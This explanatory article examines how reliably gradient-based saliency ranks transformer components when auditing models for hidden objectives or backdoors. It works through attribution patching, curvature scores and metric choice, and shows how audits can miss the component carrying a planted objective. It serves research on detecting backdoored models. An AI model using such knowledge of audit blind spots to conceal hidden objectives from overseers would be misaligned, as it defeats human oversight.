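# How far gradient saliency can be trusted to rank model components in audits

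## What a gradient ranking of components is

Gradient saliency uses derivatives to estimate which parts of a neural network matter most for something the network does. Auditors who have a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can use it to look for where in the model a concept sits, such as a hidden objective or a protected attribute like gender. A large model has too many parts to test one at a time, but a gradient gives every part a score at once. The auditor computes the gradient, sorts the parts by score and looks closely only at the top of the list. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, calls this sort of attribution the workhorse of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, and lists pruning and interpretability audits among its uses.

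*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of this kind that uses a different ranking method. The researchers gave two language models small extra weight matrices that made them promote a fictional dessert brand, or argue for Ptolemaic epicycles, on some prompts and behave normally on others. An auditor who receives such a model may have a fair idea of what to look for, but there are many places to look.

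### Components, and how many there are

Most of the models at issue are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of many neurons and works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs take their input from a running sum called the residual stream and add their output to it.

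A component is any part of the network that one can score separately: a weight, a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or a connection that carries the output of one of these to the input of another. A component's activation is its output on a given input.

The number of components to rank depends on how finely the model is divided. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use to try out methods, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, and *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) takes these 156 as its candidates. There are far more connections than components, because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of components. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 connections in the same model. Each head has three separate inputs (the query and key, which determine where it attends, and the value, which determines what it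 copies), so each pair of heads in different layers has three connections. These head-to-head connections make up 28,512 of the total. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts each connection separately at every token position, which gives about 590,000 for GPT-2 small on one short task and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

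### Testing a component directly

The straightforward way to find out whether a component matters is to intervene on it. In ablation, one replaces the component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, runs the rest of the model as usual, and measures the change in a target quantity, a single number that represents the behaviour under study. Replacing the output with its average is gentler, because the component may never output zero in normal use, and a drop in performance may then show only that the intervention put the network in an unusual state.

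Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates this with a pair of sentences. In the clean sentence, John and Mary go to a store and John hands over a bag, so the next word should be "Mary". In the corrupted sentence, Mary hands it over and the answer is "John". The target quantity is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted sentence, swaps in a single attention head's activation from the clean run, and measures how far this logit difference moves towards "Mary". The grammar and the fact that a name comes next are the same in both sentences, so the test isolates the detail that differs. An auditor who suspects gender bias could do the same with two job applications that differ only in the applicant's first name.

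Corrupted activations can also be patched into the clean run, and the two directions can disagree. Nanda considers a behaviour that either of two components can produce alone. Patching the clean activation of either one into the corrupted run restores the behaviour, so both look important. Patching a corrupted activation into the clean run has no effect, because the other component still works. Even direct tests can therefore differ on which components are important, and a gradient ranking that disagrees with one test may agree better with another.

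Each test needs its own forward pass, a full run of the model on an input. This is manageable for 156 components, but testing 32,491 connections on a hundred prompt pairs takes more than three million runs of a model that is tiny by current standards. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) left activation patching out of its comparisons on GPT-2 small because it required too much compute.

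### The gradient as a shortcut

A derivative is a slope: the change in the target quantity per unit of change in some activation or weight, for a very small change with everything else held fixed. The gradient is the collection of all these slopes. It takes little compute to calculate because the target quantity is one number. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, starts from that number and applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, so a single backward pass gives the derivative with respect to every activation and weight on the way. Nanda estimates that this takes about as much compute as two forward passes.

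To get from a slope to the effect of an intervention, write M for the target quantity, a for the component's activation in the run at hand, and a′ for the activation one would like to put in its place. If the network behaves like a straight line between a and a′, then

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient of M with respect to the activation, taken at a, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and summing. Activation patching measures the left side, and attribution patching estimates it with the right side. If a one-number activation is 2.0 in the current run and 0.5 on the other prompt, and the slope is 0.8, the estimated effect is 0.8 × (0.5 − 2.0) = −1.2. The error in the estimate depends on how much M curves between the two points.

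Two forward passes supply a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass supplies every slope. Together they take about as much compute as four forward passes per prompt pair, regardless of the number of components. For the connections of GPT-2 small, that is roughly an 8,000th of the compute needed to patch each one in turn, leaving aside some quick multiplication. For every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in the larger GPT-2 XL, Nanda gives a 30,000-fold reduction. A connection's score is the change in the earlier component's output multiplied by the slope at the later component's input. Syed and colleagues score all connections this way, sort them by absolute value and keep the top k.

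### Four choices behind a score

Attribution patching is one of many gradient methods. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the whole family with one formula, which takes the gradient of a scalar with respect to an internal object and turns the result into a score. Computing a score requires choosing the target quantity, whether to differentiate with respect to weights or activations, the set of inputs, and how to reduce many derivatives to one number. Different choices can produce quite different rankings for the same model.

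Nanda warns that the choice of target quantity "can completely change your results". When there are two candidate answers, he favours the logit difference. He advises against probabilities, since a patch may recover half of the difference in log probability but barely change the probability. Auditors can also differentiate the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the actual next token. A concept score would be closest to the auditor's question. This is a differentiable number meant to measure how strongly a concept is present, such as the output of a linear probe (a simple classifier trained to read the concept off the activations). However, the survey notes that a probe can decode information that the model never uses.

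The choice between weights and activations is easy to overlook, and it changes what the score is about. An activation gradient concerns one position in one input, and a slightly different output there. A weight gradient concerns a change that would apply to all inputs together. The chain rule ties them to each other. Where a weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output y = Wx, each token position contributes

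∂M/∂W = (∂M/∂y) xᵀ

and the gradient for W is the sum of these contributions over positions. If one averages over a dataset, the sum runs over its examples as well. Contributions with opposite signs cancel, so a weight gradient can be close to zero even where every single slope ∂M/∂y is large.

The ranking depends on the choice of inputs, because a gradient holds only for the inputs used to compute it. A head that is central to advertising a dessert may have a gradient near zero on arithmetic problems, and an auditor who does not know what triggers a hidden objective may never run a prompt on which the head matters. The ranking also depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. If patching a component raises the target quantity by 1 on one prompt pair and lowers it by 1 on another, the plain average is 0, while the average of the absolute values is 1. Kramár and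 colleagues take absolute values first for this reason.

To rank components, an audit must reduce each component's derivatives to one number. The norm, the square root of the summed squares, measures raw sensitivity. The gradient times the current activation or weight is, up to sign, a first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing the component, as setting a′ = 0 in the formula above shows. The gradient times the change in activation is attribution patching. These scores can rank the same components differently. If one neuron has slope 5 and activation 0.1, and another has slope 1 and activation 3, the norm ranks the first higher, 5 to 1, but gradient times activation ranks the second higher, 3 to 0.5. If the first neuron's activation rises to 0.3 on the other prompt while the second's stays at 3, gradient times change ranks the first higher, 1 to 0.

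Norms also depend on scale. A matrix with N entries of typical size s has a norm of about s√N, so large components score high merely by being large. For a four-layer transformer with 20 components, Ye computes the norm of the loss gradient over part of each component's weights, divides it by √N, and averages the result over 50 batches. Dividing by √N corrects for a component's size but not for its location in the model. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) found that, on ordinary web text, the squared gradient peaks sharply at the output layer, while each internal layer contributes only a few percent. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate score: they collect the loss gradients of many prompts and their paraphrases, extract the leading directions within each layer, and score a head or MLP matrix by its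 share in those directions per parameter.

### Comparing two rankings

Suppose the auditor has gradient scores and direct test results for the same set of components. Rank correlation measures how well the two orderings agree, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's rho replaces each value with its rank and takes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of components and d is the difference between a component's two ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of component pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

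Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest components in one ranking that are also among the k highest in the other. It ignores everything below the top k. When earlier research has produced a list of the components that matter, the analogous measure is precision at k, the fraction of the top k that are on the list.

Rank correlation and top-k overlap can disagree sharply. A gradient ranking of the 156 heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small could be perfect except for swapping the five most important components with the next five. Its Spearman's rho would be 0.9996, but its top-5 overlap would be zero. Conversely, when most components have effects close to zero, their order is largely noise, which lowers rho without affecting the shortlist.

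### Why a miss costs more than a false alarm

A ranking errs by placing an unimportant component high (a false positive) or an important one low (a false negative). Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a prefilter, then check components with activation patching, starting from the largest absolute score. Ruling out a false positive takes one extra forward pass per prompt pair. A false negative is never checked, because it lies below the point where the checking stops. If the auditor tests the top 500 of 32,491 connections and the one carrying the hidden objective is ranked 3,000th, the audit will miss it and may well report no problem. Nanda also holds that false negatives matter far more than false positives. As a partial remedy, Kramár and colleagues propose patching random subsets of the components that the ranking left out, and using the results to put a statistical bound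 on the size of any effect still missing.

All this assumes that a direct test follows the ranking. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) presents a defence against backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. The defence marks a head as suspicious based on a score that combines gradient sensitivity with the similarity of attention patterns. The paper acknowledges that a head with high sensitivity may simply be essential to the task. Because the label comes straight from the score, there is no direct test to catch such a false alarm.

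For an auditor who runs the direct tests, the main risk is systematic misses, and flat slopes are an obvious way to produce them. Syed and colleagues point to an extreme case that arises when the metric is the KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The KL divergence is zero for the unaltered model and can never be negative, so the unaltered model is at a minimum. Every derivative there is zero, and attribution patching therefore gives every component a score of zero. Training also moves a model towards a minimum, in this case of the loss, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives that even on a single prediction, the gradient of the usual loss shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident of the right answer. This raises the question of whether training also flattens the quantity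 that the auditor differentiates.

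## What a minimum of the loss implies for the loss gradient

At a minimum of the average loss over the training data, no small change to the weights lowers that loss. Its slope with respect to each weight must therefore be zero, since otherwise a small change to that weight would lower the loss. A point where all these slopes are zero is called a stationary point.

At a stationary point, the loss gradient can't rank components, because its norm is zero for every component, and so is gradient times weight. Gradient times activation, averaged over the training data, is also zero for an attention head. A head's output is a weight matrix times an internal vector, so scaling the output by a factor ξ has the same effect as scaling the matrix by ξ. The averaged score is the slope of the loss with respect to ξ at ξ = 1, which equals the sum over the matrix of each weight times its loss gradient,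 and every term is zero.

A weight with zero slope may still matter a great deal. Suppose a network has two weights and its loss is

L = 50(w₁ − 1)² + 0.005(w₂ − 1)²

Training ends at w₁ = w₂ = 1, where the loss gradient is zero for both weights. Setting w₁ to zero raises the loss by 50, and setting w₂ to zero raises it by 0.005. The gradient therefore ranks the two weights equally, although their importance differs by a factor of 10,000.

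### Scoring by curvature

The missing information is in the second derivatives. For a change δ in the weights θ, the Taylor expansion of the loss begins

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient of the loss and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The diagonal entry h_kk is the curvature along weight k. The other entries describe interactions, meaning how the slope for one weight changes when another weight moves.

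In 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, used this expansion to decide which weights to prune from a network. They defined a weight's saliency as the change in training error when one deletes it, and made three assumptions to estimate it cheaply. Training has converged, so g is zero. Deleting several weights costs the sum of what deleting each one costs, so the interactions drop out. The error is close to quadratic, so higher-order terms are negligible. Deleting weight k, whose value is u_k, then costs

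s_k = ½ h_kk u_k²

In the two-weight example the curvatures are 100 and 0.01, and the formula gives 50 and 0.005, exactly the increases in loss from deleting each weight. Real networks satisfy the assumptions less well. Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network that recognised handwritten digits and had about 2,600 weights. The full Hessian would have had about 6.5 million entries, but the diagonal took about as much compute as a gradient. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. The predicted error matched the actual error for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights, but then diverged from it, partly because the interactions between deleted weights added up.

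Interactions matter to an auditor because ablating a head removes the contributions of all its weights at once. Take the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² with both weights at 1. Each has a saliency of ½, which suggests that deleting both would raise the loss by 1, but it would actually raise it by 2. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993), Hassibi and Stork reported strong interactions in every problem they had examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, replaces the score for weight q with w_q²/(2[H⁻¹]_qq), the increase in loss from deleting the weight when all the others may adjust to compensate. In this example that increase is zero, since w₂ can rise to 2 when w₁ is deleted. This score suits someone who wants a smaller network, but an ablation holds the other weights fixed, so an auditor who wants to know what the model relies on now should prefer the answer ½.

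Curvature is also useful when the metric is the KL divergence from the original model, because attribution patching then scores every component zero. For this reason, *CoCurve* (2026), a pruning method for language models, uses the second-order term. It shows that one can compute the curvature from the first derivatives of the logits, which can be nonzero even when the gradient of the divergence is zero.

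Pruning research still relies on the assumption that training has converged to a minimum of the loss. *SwiftPrune* (2025) makes this assumption, as does the classical analysis that *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) builds on. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) object in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* that common training practice gives no reason to expect convergence. Early stopping, for instance, ends training before the training loss reaches a minimum. Their alternative keeps the gradient term and scores a weight by |½ h_kk u_k² − g_k u_k|, approximating the curvature. At a true minimum, the gradient is zero and this reduces to the Optimal Brain Damage score.

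### Spread across examples

The average gradient can be zero even when the gradients for individual examples are not. Suppose training fits a single number w to the targets 1 and 3, with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w − 3)². The average loss is lowest at w = 2, where the slopes of the two losses are +1 and −1, which average to zero.

Taking absolute values before averaging keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling. If component A scores +3 and −3 on two examples and component B scores +0.1 and −0.1, both average zero, but their mean absolute scores are 3 and 0.1.

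Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, gave a statistical argument for such a score. Write y for gradient times activation on one example. After enough training the average of y tends to zero, but y still varies between examples. If it follows a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, then

E|y| = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

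The paper then calls the mean absolute value proportional to the variance, but the formula contains the standard deviation. The factor of 0.80 also assumes a normal distribution. Component A's scores have a standard deviation of 3 and a mean absolute value of 3, so their ratio is 1 instead of 0.80. The two measures are therefore guaranteed to rank components the same way only if all the score distributions have the same shape.

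The components' score distributions may differ in shape when a behaviour is rare. Suppose one component scores +10 or −10, equally often, on 1% of examples and zero on the rest, while another scores +0.5 or −0.5 on every example. The first has a larger standard deviation (1 against 0.5) but a smaller mean absolute score (0.1 against 0.5). An auditor looking for a component that only a rare trigger activates would do better to rank by the standard deviation or the largest scores than by the mean absolute score.

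Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, scored each attention head by the mean absolute slope of the loss with respect to a switch on the head's output. They found the absolute value "crucial" to stop examples from cancelling. By pruning the lowest-ranked heads first, they could remove about 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% in BERT, an early language model, without noticeably reducing performance. They computed the translation model's scores on earlier test sets, so the average slopes did not have to be zero even without the absolute value.

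When a program handles examples in batches, the order of operations matters. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) describes its per-batch score as the absolute value of a product summed over the batch, among other dimensions. If the sum is taken before the absolute value, examples within a batch can still cancel. At a stationary point, the average over a random batch of B examples would be pure sampling noise, with a typical size of about σ/√B. Ye's batch-averaged gradient norm would also be noise of this kind. Such noise can still rank components by their spread, but the score shrinks as the batches grow and reaches zero when one batch holds the whole training set.

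Curvature gives another reason to expect spread to reflect importance. For a loss based on log probability, if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies in the data, the average squared per-example gradient of a weight equals its curvature. *LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) uses an approximation of this kind to avoid computing second derivatives. When the equality holds, squaring gradient times weight and averaging over examples gives h_kk u_k², which is twice the Optimal Brain Damage score. The equality also holds for a switch that scales a whole head, and the curvature for that switch includes the interactions among the head's weights.

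### Examples that the model fits exactly

None of this holds if the model fits every training example exactly. With squared error ½(t − o)², where t is the target and o the output, an example's gradient is −(t − o) times the slope of the output. When o equals t for every example, all these gradients are zero, so every component's mean absolute score is zero.

Hassibi and Stork trained a network of this sort on the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had nine weights and reached zero error on all the input patterns, so no score built from its loss gradients could distinguish the weights. But deleting the smallest weight, or the one that Optimal Brain Damage selected, broke the function in a way that retraining could not repair. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and kept the error at zero by adjusting the rest. With squared error, the curvature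 can still be used at an exact fit because it depends on the slopes of the output.

Scores can go wrong well before the error reaches zero. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky trained small networks to switch on when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule about A and B, which by their count accounts for 15 of the 16 cases, and another learned the exception. When scored with the slope of the squared error, the rule unit got 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033, so the exception unit wrongly ranked higher. The networks learned the exception last, so its error was still larger and dominated the gradient. With the absolute error |t − o|, whose slope does not shrink as the output nears the target, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. A ranking by loss gradient can therefore favour components for what the model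 is still learning over components for what it already does well.

Language models usually train on cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability p that the model gives to the correct token. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains that the main term of an example's gradient has a factor of 1 − p. An exact fit requires p = 1, which finite logits never reach, but a model that has memorised a small fine-tuning set can come close.

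Accounting for curvature does not correct the ranking in that case, because cross-entropy flattens out. Suppose there are two possible answers and the logit difference is 6.9, so the correct answer has a probability of about 0.999. Ablating a component that supplies the whole difference lowers that probability to 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.69. The first-order estimate of this increase is 0.001 × 6.9, or about 0.007, and adding the second-order term raises it to only about 0.03. Both estimates miss most of the effect because they use only the shape of the loss near the current output, where the loss is saturated.

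### Inputs from outside the training data

At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient averaged over the training data is zero, but the average over other data need not be. On a different set of texts, the model may predict some things too often and others too rarely, and the gradient then gives the direction of the correction. Ma and colleagues rely on this when they score groups of weights in language models using ten short text samples. They argue that the first-order term, which earlier work set to zero, is usable because the samples do not come from the original training data.

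A small sample is enough by itself to make the average gradient nonzero at a minimum of the loss. With ten examples drawn from the training set, the average gradient would typically be about a third of the per-example standard deviation, since 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. It shrinks towards zero as more training examples are added, but on a different kind of text it settles at some other value.

An auditor's prompts might resemble a small part of the training data, such as the 0.1% from which the model learned a hidden objective. The stationarity condition barely limits the gradient on that part. If the average gradient there is g, an average gradient of only −g/999 on the other 99.9% of the data is enough to cancel it.

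Even a nonzero gradient can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a component. Suppose the loss is 50(w − 1)² on the training data, so that training ends at w = 1, and 50(w − 0.99)² on the auditor's prompts. The slope on those prompts is then 1, so to first order, deleting the weight should lower the loss by 1. Deleting it actually raises the loss by 49. The first-order estimate is wrong because the gradient reflects the slight mismatch between the two datasets, while nearly all the effect of deletion comes from the curvature.

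Evidence from pruning suggests that such gradients still carry some information. When Ma and colleagues used a gradient score for whole groups of weights to remove 20% of LLaMA-7B without retraining, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text rose from 12.6 to 22.3. Random removal gave 27.5, and removing the groups with the smallest weights gave 582. In *Beyond Size*, Das and Ranjan (2023) also use normalised gradients from a few samples, and report better results than pruning by weight size. These tests measure damage to a model's general ability, so they don't show whether such a ranking would find one specific concept.

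### Weight decay

Most large models train with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. In its classical form it adds an L2 penalty to the loss, so that training minimises

L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The gradient of this sum is zero at its minimum, which means that ∇L(θ) + λθ = 0. The loss gradient itself is then

∇L(θ) = −λθ

The gradient is no longer zero, but it is just −λw. Gradient times weight is therefore −λw², which ranks weights by their squared size. With λ = 0.01, a weight of 2 has gradient −0.02 and score −0.04, while a weight of 0.5 has gradient −0.005 and score −0.0025. An auditor could produce the same ranking from the weights alone, without running the model. Le Cun and colleagues devised their score to avoid assuming that a weight's size equals its saliency.

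A weight's size is somewhat informative under weight decay, because the penalty shrinks unneeded weights the most. Adding this penalty with λ = 0.01 to the first example of this section leaves w₁ at almost exactly 1 and reduces w₂ to 0.5. The scores are then −0.01 and −0.0025, which puts the weights in the right order. But the scores differ only by a factor of 4, while the true increases in loss from deletion, 50 and about 0.004, differ by a factor of more than 13,000. In a real network even the order can be wrong, since a small weight that multiplies a large activation may matter more than a large weight that multiplies a small one.

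Decoupled weight decay leads to a different formula. The optimiser Adam divides each weight's gradient by r, a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. AdamW, the decoupled version, does not divide the decay term by r. When the gradient update and the decay balance on average, the loss gradient is roughly −λrw, and gradient times weight is −λrw². With λ = 0.01, if r is 0.01 for the weight of 2 and 0.5 for the weight of 0.5, the scores are −0.0004 and −0.00125, so the smaller weight now ranks first. The ranking depends on both the size of a weight and how much its gradient varies during training.

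### Weights whose scale has no effect

Many networks have no stationary point of this kind for training to reach. Normalisation layers rescale their input to a standard size, so multiplying all the weights that feed such a layer by the same positive number leaves the network's output unchanged. Such weights are called scale-invariant. *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Ahn, Zhang and Sra, 2022) proves that if some group of weights is scale-invariant and the training objective includes an L2 penalty, the objective has no stationary point except where those weights are all zero.

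The proof takes two steps. Scaling ζ does not change the loss, so the slope of the loss along the direction of ζ is zero:

∇L(ζ) · ζ = 0

The penalty, which the paper writes as γ‖θ‖², has gradient 2γζ, which points along ζ. Shrinking the weights reduces the penalty without affecting the loss, so the loss gradient has no component along ζ to offset the penalty's gradient. The dot product of the total gradient with ζ is therefore 2γ‖ζ‖², which is positive unless ζ is zero.

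In practice, normalisation layers add a small constant ε to avoid dividing by zero, which breaks the exact invariance. Ahn and colleagues note that stationary points can then exist, but only where the layer's input is about as small as ε. The curvature there is of order 1/ε, and they show that gradient descent with step size η almost never converges to a point whose largest curvature exceeds 2/η. The loss gradient could still be zero while the penalty alone keeps the weights moving, so the result does not imply that this gradient stays large. How small it gets in real training runs has to be measured.

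Scale invariance also affects the scores directly, at every stage of training. Because ∇L(ζ) · ζ = 0, gradient times weight summed over the whole group is always zero, even if deleting the group would ruin the model, though individual weights within the group can have non-zero scores. Doubling ζ leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient norm, so ranking by the norm can give different results for two copies of a model that behave identically. A single attention head is usually not scale-invariant, because its output is added to the residual stream before normalisation and its size relative to the other outputs matters. The invariance then holds for all the weights that write to the stream, taken together.

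## What training leaves free in the gradients of other quantities

At a stationary point, the gradient of the training loss is zero. Auditors usually differentiate another quantity, such as a logit difference or a concept score, and stationarity restricts the gradients of those quantities only indirectly.

### Error times output slope

By the chain rule, the slope of the average loss with respect to a weight w is

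∂L/∂w = (1/N) Σₙ eₙ · ∂oₙ/∂w

Here N is the number of training examples, oₙ is the model's output on example n, and eₙ is the slope of that example's loss with respect to the output. For half the squared error, eₙ is the prediction error, output minus target. For cross-entropy, each logit has its own e, which is the predicted probability of that logit's token, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. The second factor, the output slope, is the change in output per unit change in w, and it depends on the network and the input but not on the target.

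Training can therefore bring the loss gradient to zero by removing the errors, without making any output slope small. In the linear model o = wx, for example, the slope of the output with respect to w is x, however well the model fits.

If some errors remain at a stationary point, then for each weight, the output slopes multiplied by their errors must sum to zero. With a single output and 1,000 training examples, each weight has 1,000 output slopes, and this equation constrains only one combination of them. In the earlier example with targets 1 and 3, the errors cancel, which satisfies the equation even though both output slopes are 1. At an exact fit, every error is zero, so the equation holds whatever the slopes are.

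Two models can make the same predictions on all the data and still have different gradients. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which the input x₂ always equals δx₁. One model computes βx₂ and the other computes βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁). The extra term is zero on every input that occurs, so the two models have the same predictions and the same loss. But the gradient with respect to x₁ is zero in the first model and −γδ in the second. In the paper's test, gradient saliency gave x₁ a score of 0.00 in the first model and 0.25 in the second.

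The paper treats the second score as an error because x₁ has no separate influence for any input that can occur. But the score is correct for an auditor who plans to ablate components. If x₁ and x₂ are the activations of two neurons that always move together, zeroing only the first changes the second model's output by γδx₁, as gradient times activation predicts, even though x₁ never varied separately from x₂ in the training data.

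Training still constrains these gradients somewhat, because it sets the weights and every slope depends on them. Each step of gradient descent moves a weight in proportion to errors times output slopes, so the slopes also helped determine the final weights. Fitting the targets can also fix weighted sums of slopes. In a network without biases whose units are ReLUs (a ReLU passes on a positive input and outputs zero otherwise), the output slopes times the weights, summed over any one layer, equal the output, so at an exact fit that sum must equal the target. And if a concept helps predict the training data, training can favor components that compute it. Stationarity allows a concept gradient to be informative, but whether a given model has an informative one must be tested.

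### A worked example with two units

Consider a network with two units that both receive the input x and whose outputs add up:

o = w₁x + w₂x

The only training example has input 1 and target 2, and training ends at w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.5. The loss is ½(2 − o)², where o is the output. Its slope with respect to each weight is −(2 − o)x, where x is the input, and this is zero because the output equals the target. Without unit one, the output is 0.5 and the loss is ½ × 1.5² = 1.125. Without unit two, the output is 1.5 and the loss is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125.

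Let the concept score be three times the output of unit one minus the output of unit two, so c = 3 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 4. Its slopes with respect to the two weights are 3 and −1. Multiplying each slope by its weight gives 4.5 and −0.5. Removing unit one lowers the concept score by 4.5, from 4 to −0.5, and removing unit two raises it by 0.5, from 4 to 4.5.

| | Unit one | Unit two |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.5 | 0.5 |
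| Loss gradient × weight | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in loss when removed | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| Concept gradient × weight | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Drop in concept score when removed | 4.5 | −0.5 |

The concept gradient gives the exact effect of each removal because this concept score is linear in the weights. If the score were nonlinear, the gradient would only approximate the effect.

The example also shows that the training data determine only the sum of the two weights, since any pair that adds up to 2 fits the target perfectly. With weights of 0.5 and 1.5, the loss and its gradient would still be zero, but the concept score would be 0 and the units' scores would be 1.5 and −1.5. The output slopes times the weights would again add up to 2, as they must.

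### Choosing the quantity

An auditor who wants to know what drives a model's answer can take the gradient of any of several quantities. These gradients differ most when the model is confident. The table gives each quantity's slope with respect to the logit of the correct answer when that answer has probability 0.999.

| Target quantity | Slope at probability 0.999 | Unaffected by adding one function to all logits? |
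|---|---|---|
| Loss on the example | −0.001 | Yes |
| Log-probability | 0.001 | Yes |
| Probability | 0.001 | Yes |
| Logit | 1 | No |
| Logit difference | 1 | Yes |
| KL divergence from the unmodified model | 0 | Yes |
| Concept score read from an earlier layer | Does not depend on the logit | Yes |

A slope of 0.001 sounds like a disaster for a ranking, but on a single prompt it need not be. For any component, the gradient of the log-probability is

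∇log p = (1 − p)(∇z − average of ∇z over the other answers)

where z is the logit of the correct answer and the average weights each other answer by its share of the remaining probability. If there are only two possible answers, this is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by 1 − p. The factor is the same for every component, so both quantities rank the components identically.

Logit difference and log-probability can rank components differently when scores are averaged over prompts. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.999 on one prompt and 0.6 on another, so that log-probability scales contributions to the logit difference by 0.001 and 0.4. Component A contributes 5 to the logit difference on the first prompt and nothing on the second, while component B contributes nothing on the first and 0.1 on the second. The average logit-difference scores are 2.5 for A and 0.05 for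 B, but the average log-probability scores are 0.0025 and 0.02, which puts B first by a factor of eight. A log-probability ranking would therefore understate the components behind a hidden behaviour that the model performs with complete confidence.

Very small gradients are also more easily dominated by noise. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) note in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that noise, for instance from the randomness of training, can dominate the loss gradient on examples where the model is highly confident.

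Switching from probability to log-probability does not help on a single input, since ∇log p is ∇p divided by p. This probably explains why *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) found hardly any difference between the two in preliminary tests on image classifiers. That paper recommends taking gradients after the softmax because probabilities are the intended output and logits are only an intermediate step. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient methods locate the relevant part of an input better when they explain logits. Both papers score inputs, so neither establishes which choice is better for scoring heads or neurons.

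The structure of a transformer gives a reason to prefer logit differences to probabilities when assigning credit to components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that components add their outputs to the residual stream, and that a logit difference is a linear function of that stream apart from the final normalisation. A head that always adds 1 to the logit difference therefore gets the same credit whatever the other components do. Credit measured in probability is less stable, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

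Logit differences can mislead in activation patching, where the corrupted run usually puts a high probability on the wrong answer. Any patch that damages the model indiscriminately makes its output more uniform, which lowers the wrong answer's logit and so raises the logit difference. The patched component then looks helpful even though the patch only did damage. Heimersheim and Nanda advise also looking at the individual logits and computing several metrics, since a metric takes little compute compared with a forward pass. Log-probability, by contrast, does not distinguish a component that raises both "John" and "Mary" from one that raises only "Mary". Accuracy and rank don't give useful gradients because they jump at thresholds and are flat everywhere else.

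The choice of quantity also matters in direct tests, so not every disagreement can be attributed to the gradient. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL to locate factual recall, and computed a ratio for how strongly the effects favour the last token of the subject. With one way of corrupting the prompts, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for the logit difference. With another, it was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for the logit difference. The paper also argues that measuring probability can miss components that work against the correct answer.

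KL divergence from the unmodified model is the extreme case. In that model, its gradient gives every component a score of zero, and Syed and colleagues differentiate task-specific metrics instead. The slope with respect to a logit is the token's current probability minus its probability in the unmodified model, and before any change the two are equal. If one instead takes the gradient in the corrupted run and measures divergence from the clean run, a token with probability 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.9 in the clean one gives a slope of −0.8. A patch also moves the model away from the point where the divergence is zero, so KL divergence is still a good metric for activation patching.

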